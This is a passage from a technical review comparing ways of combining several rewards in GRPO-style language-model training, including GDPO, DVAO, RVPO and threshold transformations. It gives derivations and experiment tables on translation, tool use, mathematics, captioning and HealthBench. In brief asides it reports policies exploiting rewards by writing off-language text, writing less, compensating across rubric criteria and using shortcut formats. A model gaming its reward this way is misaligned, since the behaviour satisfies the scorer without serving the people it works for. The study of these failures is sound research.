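Correcting the reward worked nearly as well as changing the normalisation. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for non-Chinese text, the GRPO-trained model wrote such text only 1.2% of the time. The judge's preference for that model rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, compared with 71.7% for MO-GRPO without the penalty. However, someone has to notice the exploit before adding a penalty for it, and MO-GRPO limited the exploit without one.

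A fixed scale also prevented the exploit in the Japanese task. The researchers estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and used those values throughout training. This worked almost as well as MO-GRPO, so the benefit came mainly from putting the rewards on comparable scales rather than from recalculating the scales for every group. But fixed values can fit some texts badly. Llama's readability scores averaged 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts, so a single fixed mean would make most news translations look worse than average.

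When two rewards conflict, equalising their influence can also mean that training improves neither by much. In a test on general instructions, one reward came from a reward model that tends to favour long answers, and the other favoured answers close to the length of a reference. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, almost where it started. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter.

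### The four rollouts with the order reversed

Rollouts A to D from the first section show how the order of summing and normalising affects a single group. A is correct but too long, B and C are short but wrong, and D is both wrong and too long. GRPO normalises their total rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, which have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from per-channel normalisation.

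| Rollout | GRPO | Correctness, normalised | Length, normalised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.577 | +1.732 | −1 | +0.366 |
| B | +0.577 | −0.577 | +1 | +0.211 |
| C | +0.577 | −0.577 | +1 | +0.211 |
| D | −1.732 | −0.577 | −1 | −0.789 |

Per-channel normalisation breaks the tie in favour of the correct answer, but only because correct answers are rarer than short ones in this group, which gives correctness the larger effective weight. The method does not account for which reward matters more.

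When short answers are rarer than correct ones, normalising each reward separately can score a short wrong answer above a long correct one, even if their total rewards were equal before normalisation. Suppose two rollouts are correct but too long, one is short but wrong, and one is both wrong and too long. The average of the normalised scores is then 0.366 for the short wrong answer and 0.211 for each correct one. A policy that starts with long but accurate answers may produce many such groups early in training.

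GDPO's second step standardises the sums over every rollout in the batch. Because the sums already average zero within each group, the step only divides them all by their standard deviation. This keeps the advantages from growing as designers add rewards. With ten uncorrelated rewards of equal weight, for example, the sums would have a standard deviation of about 3.16, which the step reduces to 1. Some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without this step.

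Liu and colleagues justify GDPO mainly by the number of different advantage values it can produce. Suppose a group has two rollouts, and one earns no reward. If the other earns one reward, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, using the sample standard deviation. It gives the same values if the other rollout earns both rewards. Per-channel normalisation gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, so earning both rewards produces a stronger signal than earning only one.

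In another example, Liu and colleagues wrongly write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. Three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. The second reward is 1 minus the first, so the normalised scores cancel and equal-weight GDPO also gives all three rollouts an advantage of zero.

More distinct values are useful only if the extra distinctions reflect what the designers want. If the sum expresses the intended trade-off, rollouts with the same total should tie, but per-channel normalisation introduces differences between them based on how common each score is in the group. Normalising this way is more useful when the scales and weights are arbitrary, as they often are.

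### GDPO on tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues replicated their tool-use experiments the most, with five runs per method. They trained two Qwen2.5-Instruct models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, then tested them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark for choosing and calling software functions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 17.9% to 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO. The share of answers in the correct format rose from 4.7% to 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO.

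The difference was smaller at 3 billion parameters, where GDPO led by 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 on format. The published test scores are averages without a measure of spread, so the smaller differences are uncertain. During training, GDPO reached higher rewards on both channels, but the number of steps it needed to learn the format varied more between runs.

Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's correctness reward rose about as high as GDPO's during training, but none of the model's test answers had the correct format. The unequal reward scales described in the first section probably explain this. In a group where only format varies and half the rollouts get it right, the undivided advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. In a group where only correctness varies, with half the rollouts scoring 3 and half −3, they are 3 and −3. Ordinary GRPO would give 1 and −1 in both groups, so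 dropping the division makes the correctness group count six times as much as the format group.

The mathematics experiments used three models, 40,000 competition problems and 500 training steps. With the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GRPO and GDPO both reached an almost perfect length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under both methods, but more under GDPO. After about 400 steps, correctness under GRPO began to fall and the longest answer in each batch grew sharply, although the average length reward stayed almost perfect. Under GDPO, correctness kept rising and the longest answers became shorter.

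Liu and colleagues attribute GRPO's decline to inaccurate advantage estimates. The curves fit that explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The run also stopped about 100 steps after the decline began, so it cannot show whether GDPO prevents such a decline or only delays it.

The table gives accuracy on AIME and the average over five mathematics tests.

| Model | AIME, untrained | AIME, GRPO | AIME, GDPO | Five tests, untrained | Five tests, GRPO | Five tests, GDPO |
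|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 51.7% | 51.8% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 68.0% | 68.3% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.8% | 70.6% | 70.9% |

All six trained models scored lower on AIME after training than before. Part of this loss came from shortening the answers. Before training, between 71% and 92% of the AIME answers exceeded the 4,000-token limit, and GDPO reduced this to 6.5% or less. Only runs with the conditional length reward described in the previous section scored higher on AIME than the untrained model.

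GDPO lost less on AIME than GRPO did for every model, but its lead on the five-test average was 3.2 points for the smallest model and no more than 0.5 for the two larger ones. GRPO scored higher in four of the ten individual test comparisons for those larger models. The mathematics results therefore support a clear benefit from GDPO in one run that was becoming unstable, and a small benefit in the others.

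The results for coding were similar. With rewards for passing tests and for short correct programs, GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. After Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and fewer of its answers exceeded the length limit.

### Captions and image labels

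In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when training models to describe images. They rewarded captions for accuracy, coverage of a reference caption and quality of language. All three scores ranged from 0 to 1 and had equal weights in the comparison.

Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on three rewards lowered its scores on all three caption benchmarks when the rewards were summed before normalisation, and raised them on all three when each reward was normalised separately. On DCScore, which measures correctness and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before training, 38.0 after training with the rewards summed first, and 52.0 after training with each reward normalised first. The three rewards had the same nominal range, so equal ranges do not guarantee that summing first will work.

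However, per-channel normalisation was not enough on its own. When Ye and colleagues kept it but removed their length rule, captions became 38% shorter than the untrained model's and DCScore fell to 39.0. Captions from the sum-first run were also shorter, by about 27%. Both policies may have learned to avoid mistakes by writing less. If so, normalisation and the length rule each helped to prevent this.

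The effect was small in image classification. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to identify aircraft, flowers and cars, using one reward for the correct label and one for format (*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*). Per-channel normalisation raised accuracy over GRPO in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points, but they used fixed random seeds, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

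### When rewards pull against each other

Correlation between rewards also changes how much a group counts in the update. Suppose two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 within a group, and their correlation is $\rho$. The standard deviation of their sum, which is GRPO's denominator, is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{2+2\rho}.$$

With a correlation of −0.9, the standard deviation of the total is only 0.447, because gains on one reward mostly offset losses on the other. Dividing by such a small number turns a modest difference in the total into a large advantage. The next table compares the advantages that GRPO and DVAO, the method from Jiang and colleagues, give a rollout whose total is 0.5 above the group average.

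| Correlation between rewards | GRPO's denominator | GRPO's advantage | DVAO's denominator | DVAO's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.949 | 0.26 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1.414 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.25 |
| −0.9 | 0.447 | 1.12 | 2 | 0.25 |

DVAO starts from the normalised channels, $A_k=(r_k-\bar r_k)/\sigma_k$, where $\bar r_k$ is the group mean of reward $k$. It multiplies each channel's weight $w_k$ by the channel's standard deviation and rescales the results to add up to 1:

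$$A_{\text{DVAO}}=\sum_k\frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}\cdot\frac{r_k-\bar r_k}{\sigma_k}=\frac{\sum_k w_k(r_k-\bar r_k)}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}.$$

The two factors of $\sigma_k$ cancel. What remains in the numerator is the weighted total minus its group average, exactly as in GRPO, which divides the same quantity by the standard deviation of the total. DVAO's advantage is therefore GRPO's advantage multiplied by

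$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{total}}}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}.$$

This factor is the same for every rollout in a group, so DVAO never changes their order. It can't exceed 1, because the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations. The factor reaches 1 only when all the rewards in the group are perfectly positively correlated.

In the four-rollout example, correctness and length have a correlation of −0.58, and the factor is 0.464. DVAO gives A, B and C an advantage of +0.268 each and D an advantage of −0.804. The correct answer is again tied with two wrong ones, and per-channel normalisation would have broken the tie.

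DVAO's weights in effect undo the per-channel normalisation, so the reward with the widest spread dominates again. If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with DVAO's advantage are 0.196 and 0.981, the same as under GRPO. Jiang and colleagues kept every reward between 0 and 1 in their experiments, which limits the problem.

Jiang and colleagues prove that GRPO's average squared advantage is exactly 1 in any group whose totals differ, the same as when GRPO trains on a single reward. They also argue that summing rewards before normalising them produces excessively large advantages and makes training unstable, but their proof means that negative correlation between rewards cannot make the advantages large overall. When negative correlation leaves only small differences between totals, normalisation enlarges them to the usual size.

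The normalisation method affects how much weight each group gets. GRPO gives a group in which the rewards conflict as much weight as any other. DVAO gives it less, and so does GDPO, because the normalised rewards partly cancel. With two equally weighted rewards, GDPO's advantages are about a third as large in a group where the rewards have a correlation of −0.9 as in one where they are uncorrelated. Giving conflicting groups less weight is sensible if the small differences in total reward are mostly judging errors. It could be harmful if the rewards conflict mainly on hard problems, where correct answers need to be long, because the policy would learn less from those problems.

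DVAO's other claimed benefit, a form of regularisation across objectives, is weaker. Jiang and colleagues base this claim on their finding that the rate at which the advantage changes with any one reward depends on how well the rollout did on all the rewards. But the update uses only the advantage itself, not its rate of change. GRPO's advantage also has a similar dependence, because it too is divided by a quantity calculated from every reward.

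### Why GDPO did so badly in one comparison

Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, which had not had instruction training, with rewards for correctness and for keeping answers within 4,000 tokens. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. "Within limit" is the share of answers no longer than 4,000 tokens.

| Training | 4B accuracy | 4B within limit | 8B accuracy | 8B within limit |
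|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.78% | 90.41% | 33.31% | 94.28% |
| Correctness reward only | 39.91% | 77.84% | 52.57% | 63.47% |
| Sum, then normalise (GRPO) | 38.99% | 96.39% | 46.26% | 98.71% |
| Normalise, then sum | 38.75% | 96.23% | 45.42% | 98.84% |
| GDPO | 13.41% | 97.81% | 14.69% | 99.99% |
| DVAO | 42.19% | 99.91% | 47.49% | 99.92% |

GDPO cut the 4B model's accuracy roughly in half and damaged the 8B model even more. This looks incompatible with Liu and colleagues' results, where GDPO outperformed GRPO on average for every model.

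Before training, more than 90% of the base models' answers were already within the length limit, whereas the models in the earlier experiments averaged between 37% and 67%. The length channel was therefore nearly saturated from the start, and normalisation gives the rare failures in such a channel very large advantages. This can't be the whole explanation, because the run that normalised and then summed used the same channel scores and reached 38.75%.

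As Jiang and colleagues describe the methods, the only difference between GDPO and that run is the batch-wise step. This step divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, including groups whose advantages are all zero. If only one group in ten has any variation, the zeros shrink the standard deviation to about a third, so the nonzero advantages become about three times as large. Liu and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which replaces groups in which every rollout has the same total reward. This would have limited the effect, but Jiang and colleagues do not report using it.

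That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Jiang and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which largely cancels a constant rescaling of the gradient but adjusts only gradually when the scale changes. Their batches were also smaller (128 prompts instead of 512), which makes the batch's standard deviation less stable. The two teams also trained on different problems, and Liu and colleagues used a looser upper clipping limit.

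The tool-use results make it less likely that the batch-wise step is consistently harmful. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Jiang and colleagues measured 60.13% accuracy for GDPO, which failed badly in mathematics, but only 44.25% for the version without the batch-wise step, below the untrained model's 47.83%. GDPO's results also fluctuated without a clear pattern when the researchers varied the reward weights. These results look more like instability in particular runs than a steady loss caused by normalising each channel.

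Normalising first and summing first gave almost the same accuracy in mathematics, so the comparison is weak evidence about which order is better. DVAO's gain over the sum, 3.2 points on the 4B model and 1.2 on the 8B model, is easier to interpret. The two methods rank the rollouts in every group identically, so any real benefit must come from changing how much each group counts. Each of these figures comes from a single reported result. Repeating the GDPO run from the same base model, with and without dynamic sampling and with several random seeds, would show whether the collapse comes from the method or the set-up.

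## Penalising uneven scores across goals

Per-channel normalisation puts reward channels on a common scale, but GDPO then averages them, so a high score on one goal can still offset a failure on another. Other rules for combining rewards limit this by giving low scores extra influence. They suit tasks where every goal is essential, but they can also penalise an answer that succeeds at the hardest goal and fails at an easier one.

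### When one goal offsets another

The usual rubric reward is a weighted sum of the criteria an answer meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls it *compensation* when an answer misses a critical criterion and recovers the lost reward by meeting easier ones. The medical rubrics that Montero and colleagues used to test RVPO give an essential criterion a weight of 1 and an optional one 0.3. Suppose an answer about chest pain fails to tell the patient to seek emergency care, which is essential. It loses 1 point, but it can gain 1.2 by meeting four more optional criteria, such as defining a medical term.

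Compensation is sometimes acceptable, since most designers would accept a slightly less friendly answer if it were much more accurate. It is a problem when a goal is a requirement, because high scores on other goals can still make up for failing it in the sum.

One remedy is to group the criteria that must all hold and award the group's points only to answers that meet every one. Meeting one criterion in the group then can't make up for failing another, but the group no longer gives partial credit. If no rollout meets all five criteria in a group, the policy learns nothing from the difference between meeting four and meeting none.

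Smoother rules keep partial credit. *C-MORAL* (2026), a method for training language models to improve molecules on several properties at once, uses the geometric mean with GRPO. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3. Here, a small increase in the lower score raises the geometric mean nine times as much as the same increase in the higher one. Unlike a soft minimum, the geometric mean needs non-negative scores, and per-channel normalisation makes every below-average score negative.

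### Between the mean and the minimum

RVPO first normalises each of the $M$ channels within the group, as GDPO does. If $Z_j$ is a rollout's normalised score on channel $j$, its advantage before the final batch-wise step is

$$A=-\frac1k\ln\left(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-kZ_j}\right).$$

This is the worst-case formula from the discussion of ensembles, applied to different goals instead of several estimates of one goal. The *risk coefficient* $k$ sets how much low scores influence the result. When $k$ is close to zero, the result is close to the mean. As $k$ grows, the result approaches the minimum, because the exponential of the lowest score outweighs all the others.

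For small $k$ the formula acts as a penalty on the variance across channels. Let $\mu$ be the rollout's mean score, $\delta_j=Z_j-\mu$ its deviation on channel $j$, and $\sigma^2$ the average of the squared deviations. Taking the mean out of the exponentials gives

$$A=\mu-\frac1k\ln\left(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-k\delta_j}\right).$$

When $k\delta_j$ is small, $e^{-k\delta_j}$ is close to $1-k\delta_j+k^2\delta_j^2/2$. The deviations average zero, so the middle term disappears and the average of the exponentials is about $1+k^2\sigma^2/2$. Since $\ln(1+y)\approx y$ for small $y$,

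$$A\approx\mu-\frac k2\,\sigma^2.$$

The rate at which the advantage changes with one channel's score is that channel's weight:

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial Z_j}=\frac{e^{-kZ_j}}{\sum_{l}e^{-kZ_l}}.$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1. For a rollout with scores of −1 and 1 and $k=1$, they are 0.88 for the lower score and 0.12 for the higher one.

Montero and colleagues also tested the variance penalty directly, as $\mu-\beta\sigma^2$. Unlike the soft minimum, this version can lower a rollout's advantage when the rollout improves on a channel. Its derivative with respect to $Z_j$ is $\frac1M\left[1-2\beta(Z_j-\mu)\right]$, which is negative once $Z_j$ is more than $1/(2\beta)$ above the rollout's mean. That threshold is 0.5 at $\beta=1$, the value they chose for the medical runs.

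### The only correct answer ranks third

In the four-rollout example, A is correct but too long, B and C are short but wrong, and D is wrong and too long. The table applies four rules to their normalised scores.

| Rollout | Correctness | Length | Mean | Soft minimum, $k=1$ | Minimum | Variance penalty, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.732 | −1 | +0.366 | −0.370 | −1 | −1.500 |
| B | −0.577 | +1 | +0.211 | −0.072 | −0.577 | −0.411 |
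| C | −0.577 | +1 | +0.211 | −0.072 | −0.577 | −0.411 |
| D | −0.577 | −1 | −0.789 | −0.811 | −1 | −0.833 |

The mean ranks the correct answer, A, first. The soft minimum ranks it below both short wrong answers at $k=1$, and at any $k$ above about 0.26. For A, the weight on correctness is only 0.06 and the weight on length is 0.94. The hard minimum ties A with D, which fails at everything, and the variance penalty ranks A last.

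RVPO then subtracts the batch mean from the advantages and divides by the batch's standard deviation. If every group in the batch looked like this one, A's advantage would be −0.13, B's and C's would be +0.86, and D's would be −1.59. The update would make the correct answer slightly less likely and the short wrong ones more likely. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that ordinary GRPO can also give a correct rollout a negative advantage when its auxiliary rewards are low enough, but in this group GRPO gives A an advantage of +0.577.

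### Which failures count most

The example follows from a general property of the soft minimum. The logarithm in the formula doesn't affect the order of the rollouts, so ranking them by the soft minimum is the same as ranking them by $-\sum_j e^{-kZ_j}$. A pass-or-fail channel can add only two different values to that sum. Passing therefore earns a fixed amount, whatever the rollout's other scores are, and the soft minimum ranks the group exactly as a weighted sum would. If a share $p$ of the group passes a criterion, its weight in that sum is

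$$e^{k\sqrt{p/(1-p)}}-e^{-k\sqrt{(1-p)/p}}.$$

The next table gives the weights for a group of 16 rollouts, relative to a criterion that half of them pass.

| Rollouts that pass | Weight under the mean | Weight under the soft minimum, $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 2.07 | 0.54 |
| 8 of 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 of 16 | 2.07 | 20.1 |

The mean of the normalised channels gives extra weight to both rare successes and rare failures. At $k=1$ the soft minimum gives extra weight only to rare failures, and raising $k$ to 2 increases the 20.1 in the table to about 319. The soft minimum therefore heavily penalises a rollout for missing a criterion that nearly every other rollout meets, but rewards it little for being the only one to meet a hard criterion.

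RVPO gives the most weight to a rollout's lowest-scoring channel. The first version of the paper described this as weighting channels by difficulty, on the grounds that the policy finds the lowest channel hardest. That would be true of raw scores, but a normalised score only shows how a rollout compares with its group, and the lowest scores come from failing where the other rollouts in the group succeeded. Measurements from 3B training runs in the October 2026 version fit this. The consistently weakest rubric position received 1.009 times an equal share of the weight under the soft minimum and 0.922 times under the hard minimum.

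With pass-or-fail criteria, penalising unevenness changes the gaps between advantages. Suppose there are two criteria and half the group passes each. The mean gives −1 for passing neither, 0 for passing one and 1 for passing both. The soft minimum with $k=1$ gives −1, −0.43 and 1, so an answer that passes only one criterion scores closer to one that fails both than to one that passes both. This pushes the policy more strongly towards satisfying all criteria at once, provided that some rollouts already do.

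### HealthBench over five runs

The largest test of RVPO is the medical training described in the first section, with 5 to 17 judged criteria per prompt and checkpoints scored on HealthBench. Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters for 300 steps each, using 96 prompts per step from a set of 20,000. In the RVPO runs, $k$ rose steadily from 0.5 to 2, so training began close to the mean.

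The first version reported one run per setting. The October 2026 version repeated the main comparison with five runs for each method and model size. The table gives the 7B scores from both versions.

| Version | GDPO, best | GDPO, final | RVPO, best | RVPO, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, one run | 0.198 | 0.026 | 0.230 | 0.204 |
| October 2026, average of five runs | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.214 | 0.152 |

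GDPO collapsed again in repeated runs, losing 89% of its best score on average, while RVPO lost 29%. But RVPO's decline was 0.062, more than double the 0.026 in the original single run. Montero and colleagues had picked the schedule for $k$ because that run kept the most at the end, so some of the original result was probably luck.

The paper's claims changed too. According to the abstract on Apple's page for the first version, RVPO kept its accuracy "without the late-stage degradation observed in other multi-reward methods". The new version claims only that RVPO reduces the decline and that its average best and final scores are higher than GDPO's at each model size. The first version also gave a p-value below 0.001 for RVPO's lead at 14B, where it scored 0.261 against 0.215. That test resampled the questions, so it accounted for the choice of questions but not for differences between training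 runs. Comparing five runs measures those differences directly.

The single runs in the first version remain useful because they cover more kinds of reward. Each cell in the next table gives the best score, then the final score.

| Training reward | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holistic score from the judge | 0.154, 0.072 | 0.193, 0.193 | 0.234, 0.234 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 0.190, 0.053 | 0.221, 0.102 | 0.236, 0.000 |
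| GDPO | 0.192, 0.117 | 0.198, 0.026 | 0.215, 0.000 |
| Hard minimum | 0.181, 0.124 | 0.191, 0.000 | 0.225, 0.190 |
| Variance penalty | 0.184, 0.011 | 0.227, 0.178 | 0.188, 0.163 |
| RVPO | 0.189, 0.147 | 0.230, 0.204 | 0.261, 0.236 |

The 3B run with one holistic score ended at less than half of its best result, so performance can decline late in training even with a single reward channel. The 7B and 14B runs with that reward ended at their best scores, so it is hard to say how common this decline is. The 14B run with the weighted sum collapsed completely.

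These runs also give reason to doubt that compensation fully explains GDPO's lower scores. A weighted sum allows compensation just as an average does, yet the best weighted-sum checkpoint at 7B scored 0.221, much closer to RVPO's score than to GDPO's.

HealthBench divides its criteria into five areas, and Montero and colleagues compared the best 7B checkpoints on each. GDPO scored 47.0% for communication quality and 11.1% for completeness, while RVPO scored 45.1% and 15.2%. RVPO was also about 3 points higher on accuracy and context awareness, and 2.4 points lower on following instructions. Montero and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that GDPO exploited the easy goals and neglected the hard ones. But communication quality was the highest-scoring area for every method, including those that scored poorly overall, and the weighted sum beat GDPO in all five areas. The five areas also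 differ from the channels used in training, which varied by prompt. The results are consistent with high scores on some goals making up less for low scores on others under RVPO, but they aren't strong evidence of it.

### Two rewards for tool use

RVPO made less difference when the rewards came from two automatic checks. Montero and colleagues followed the tool-calling recipe from the GDPO experiments, with the same two model sizes and a fixed $k$ of 1, and averaged the test results over five runs. The policy learned the required format sooner than under GDPO, but its accuracy at choosing and calling functions was about the same. On graduate-level science questions, where they ran each setting once, the methods did not differ clearly.

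It makes sense that the rule helped with format. A badly formatted tool call fails however good its contents are, so a designer would not want a high content score to make up for a low format score. But a long answer to a mathematics problem may still be useful if it is correct.

### An unstable choice of $k$

The soft minimum needs a value for $k$, and the single-run sweep at 7B gives little guidance. These are the HealthBench scores for runs that held $k$ constant, with GDPO at one end and the hard minimum at the other.

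| $k$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.198 | 0.207 | 0.171 | 0.194 | 0.225 | 0.241 | 0.202 | 0.191 |
| Final | 0.026 | 0.129 | 0.095 | 0.015 | 0.083 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

The final scores fall sharply at $k=1$ and recover at $k=2$ and $k=5$. If a moderate penalty for unevenness prevented the decline, they should rise and then fall as $k$ increases. For every constant value of $k$, the score dropped by at least 0.076 between the best and final checkpoints.

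Schedules that raised $k$ during training were just as erratic. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 produced the most stable run, with a final score of 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave a best score of only 0.143 and a final score of 0.000. Random variation between runs is at least as likely to explain this gap as the small difference in starting $k$, and only repeated runs of both schedules could show which is responsible.

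Montero and colleagues suggest using a short pilot run to find the scale of $k$ at which the approximate variance penalty equals a typical rollout's lowest score. In the rubric runs they analysed, this value was about 4.4. Of the runs with constant $k$, the closest to that value ($k=5$) reached the highest peak score in the sweep but lost most of it by the end. They present the rule as a rough guide and say it still needs testing with other group sizes and numbers of channels.

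### Reweighted GDPO

A different change to GDPO did as well as the soft minimum in a single run. In the standard GDPO and RVPO runs, Montero and colleagues multiplied each criterion's score by its priority weight before normalising. For a pass-or-fail criterion, normalisation cancels the weight. An optional criterion weighted 0.3 then has the same normalised scores as an essential one weighted 1, so GDPO and RVPO were trained without the rubric's priorities in the main comparison.

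With the weights applied after normalising, the 7B GDPO run finished at 0.213, which was also its best score. Standard GDPO had finished at 0.026 and standard RVPO at 0.204. GDPO's collapse may therefore be partly due to treating minor criteria as equal to essential ones. But the weights can't be the whole explanation, because the run on the weighted sum also used them and fell to 0.102.

Combining the two changes did not help. RVPO with weights applied after normalisation finished at 0.078 with the standard schedule, 0.000 with the schedule from 1 to 2, and 0.106 with a constant $k$ of 2. Montero and colleagues attribute this to the weights shrinking the scores of low-priority criteria towards zero, so that they stop affecting the soft minimum too early. The next check is reweighted GDPO over five runs. If it keeps its final score, the medical results would give little reason to prefer a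 soft minimum to a mean with the right weights.

### A noisy channel gains influence

A rule that gives more weight to low scores could also give more weight to scoring errors. To test this, Montero and colleagues corrupted the judge's verdicts on the weakest rubric position in 3B runs, five per condition. The table gives that position's weight as a multiple of an equal share, which is always 1 for GDPO.

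| Corruption of the channel | RVPO | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.009 | 0.922 |
| Flip 25% of verdicts | 1.122 | 1.703 |
| Flip 50% of verdicts | 1.194 | 2.095 |
| Change 25% of passes to fails | 1.060 | 1.174 |

Flipping half the judge's verdicts makes its scores random. Neither the hard minimum nor RVPO detects this. The hard minimum gave the judge's channel more than twice its equal share, and RVPO gave it about 19% more than an equal share.

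Normalisation explains why a noisy channel gets more weight. If only one rollout in 16 meets a criterion, each failure gets a normalised score of −0.26. If the verdicts are coin tosses, about half the rollouts fail and each failure scores about −1, so the noisy channel is much more likely to supply a rollout's lowest score.

The corruption changed HealthBench scores by no more than 0.008. Montero and colleagues treat this as no detectable harm, not as proof that noise is harmless. A large effect would have been surprising because, with 10 criteria for example, a channel at 1.194 times its equal share still has only 12% of the weight. The errors were also random and independent for each rollout, so these tests do not cover a judge that consistently misreads one kind of answer, which would push the policy in one direction.

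They also gave the weak channel a priority weight of 0.2 after normalising it, which lowered its share to 0.826 times an equal share under RVPO and 0.304 times under the hard minimum. Designers can therefore reduce the influence of an unreliable or unimportant channel, but they have to identify it first.

### Thresholds for each goal

RVPO penalises a low score relative to the group even if the answer is good enough on every goal. Two earlier methods use a fixed standard for each goal instead. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, add up transformed rewards of the form

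$$u=\sum_i\log\sigma\left(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $r_i$ is the score from the reward model for goal $i$ and $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt.

Wang and colleagues derive the formula from their aim that the trained policy should favour answers in proportion to their chance of being good. With a KL penalty of strength $\gamma$, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{u/\gamma}$, so $u$ should be the logarithm of that chance. A reward model trained on comparisons predicts the chance that one answer beats another as $\sigma$ of the difference in their scores. If "good" means better than the reference answer, the logarithm of that prediction is the reward for one goal. If the judgements for different goals are independent given the prompt and the answer,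 the chance that an answer is good on all of them is the product of the separate chances, and its logarithm is the sum of the rewards for each goal.

Suppose one answer has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each of two goals, while another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Relative to the references, the first answer's raw scores are 2.20 on both goals and the second's are −0.20 and 4.60, so each answer's scores sum to about 4.4. The chance of being good on both goals is 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. With $\gamma=1$, training on the transformed sum therefore favours the first answer by a factor of 1.8.

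The transformation also limits the reward for improving answers that are already good. Raising the chance from 0.99 to 0.999 makes an answer about ten times as likely when training uses raw scores, but only 1.01 times as likely when it uses transformed ones. A reward model probably can't distinguish such answers reliably, so with raw scores a tiny, doubtful difference would change the policy a lot.

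Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took their transformation from economics. The *Inada conditions* describe a person who gains less from each extra unit of a good and gains enormously from the first units. With the settings they chose, a reward $r$ with threshold $\tau$ becomes

$$\begin{cases}\ln(r-\tau+1) & \text{if } r>\tau,\\ \beta\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau.\end{cases}$$

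Above the threshold, each further point counts for less. Below it, each lost point carries the same penalty, $\beta$ (set to 2), however low the score falls, so the formula follows only part of the economic idea.

The next table compares the rules on two answers, P and Q. P scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while Q scores 0.5 for both. All references and thresholds are 0. The last rule transforms only harmlessness, as in the experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues.

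| Rule | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Soft minimum of the raw scores, $k=1$ | −1.31 | 0.50 |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | −2.18 | −0.95 |
| Inada rule on harmlessness | −1.00 | 0.91 |

All three alternatives rank the balanced answer, Q, higher, but they differ once both answers are safe. If all the scores rise by 5, P scores 8 and 3, and Q scores 5.5 on each goal. The soft minimum still puts Q ahead by 1.81, as before. Under the log-sigmoid rule, Q's lead shrinks from 1.23 to 0.04 because both answers are now well above the references. The Inada rule now ranks P higher, since extra helpfulness still earns full credit. A threshold therefore penalises unevenness mainly when an answer is below standard, which is closer to what a safety requirement usually means.

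This advantage mostly disappears with pass-or-fail scores. Both transformations act on each reward separately, so they can only change the two values that a pass-or-fail reward takes. The total is still a weighted sum of the original scores, with different weights, so an answer can still make up for failing one criterion by passing others.

### What the threshold methods achieved

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, using a separate 220-million-parameter reward model for each goal. For comparison, they also trained on weighted sums of the raw scores, trying nine weights and keeping the best. They counted an answer as a win if a larger evaluator scored it above the starting policy's median on both goals.

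The transformed sum won more often than the raw sum at every level of KL divergence and in best-of-$k$ sampling, where $k$ is the number of answers. Wang and colleagues credit the improvement near the starting policy, where there was little reward hacking, to the rule's preference for balanced answers. Further from the starting policy, the raw sum's win rate fell and the gap grew much wider. In separate runs with one reward, the transformation also reduced two shortcuts, writing answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

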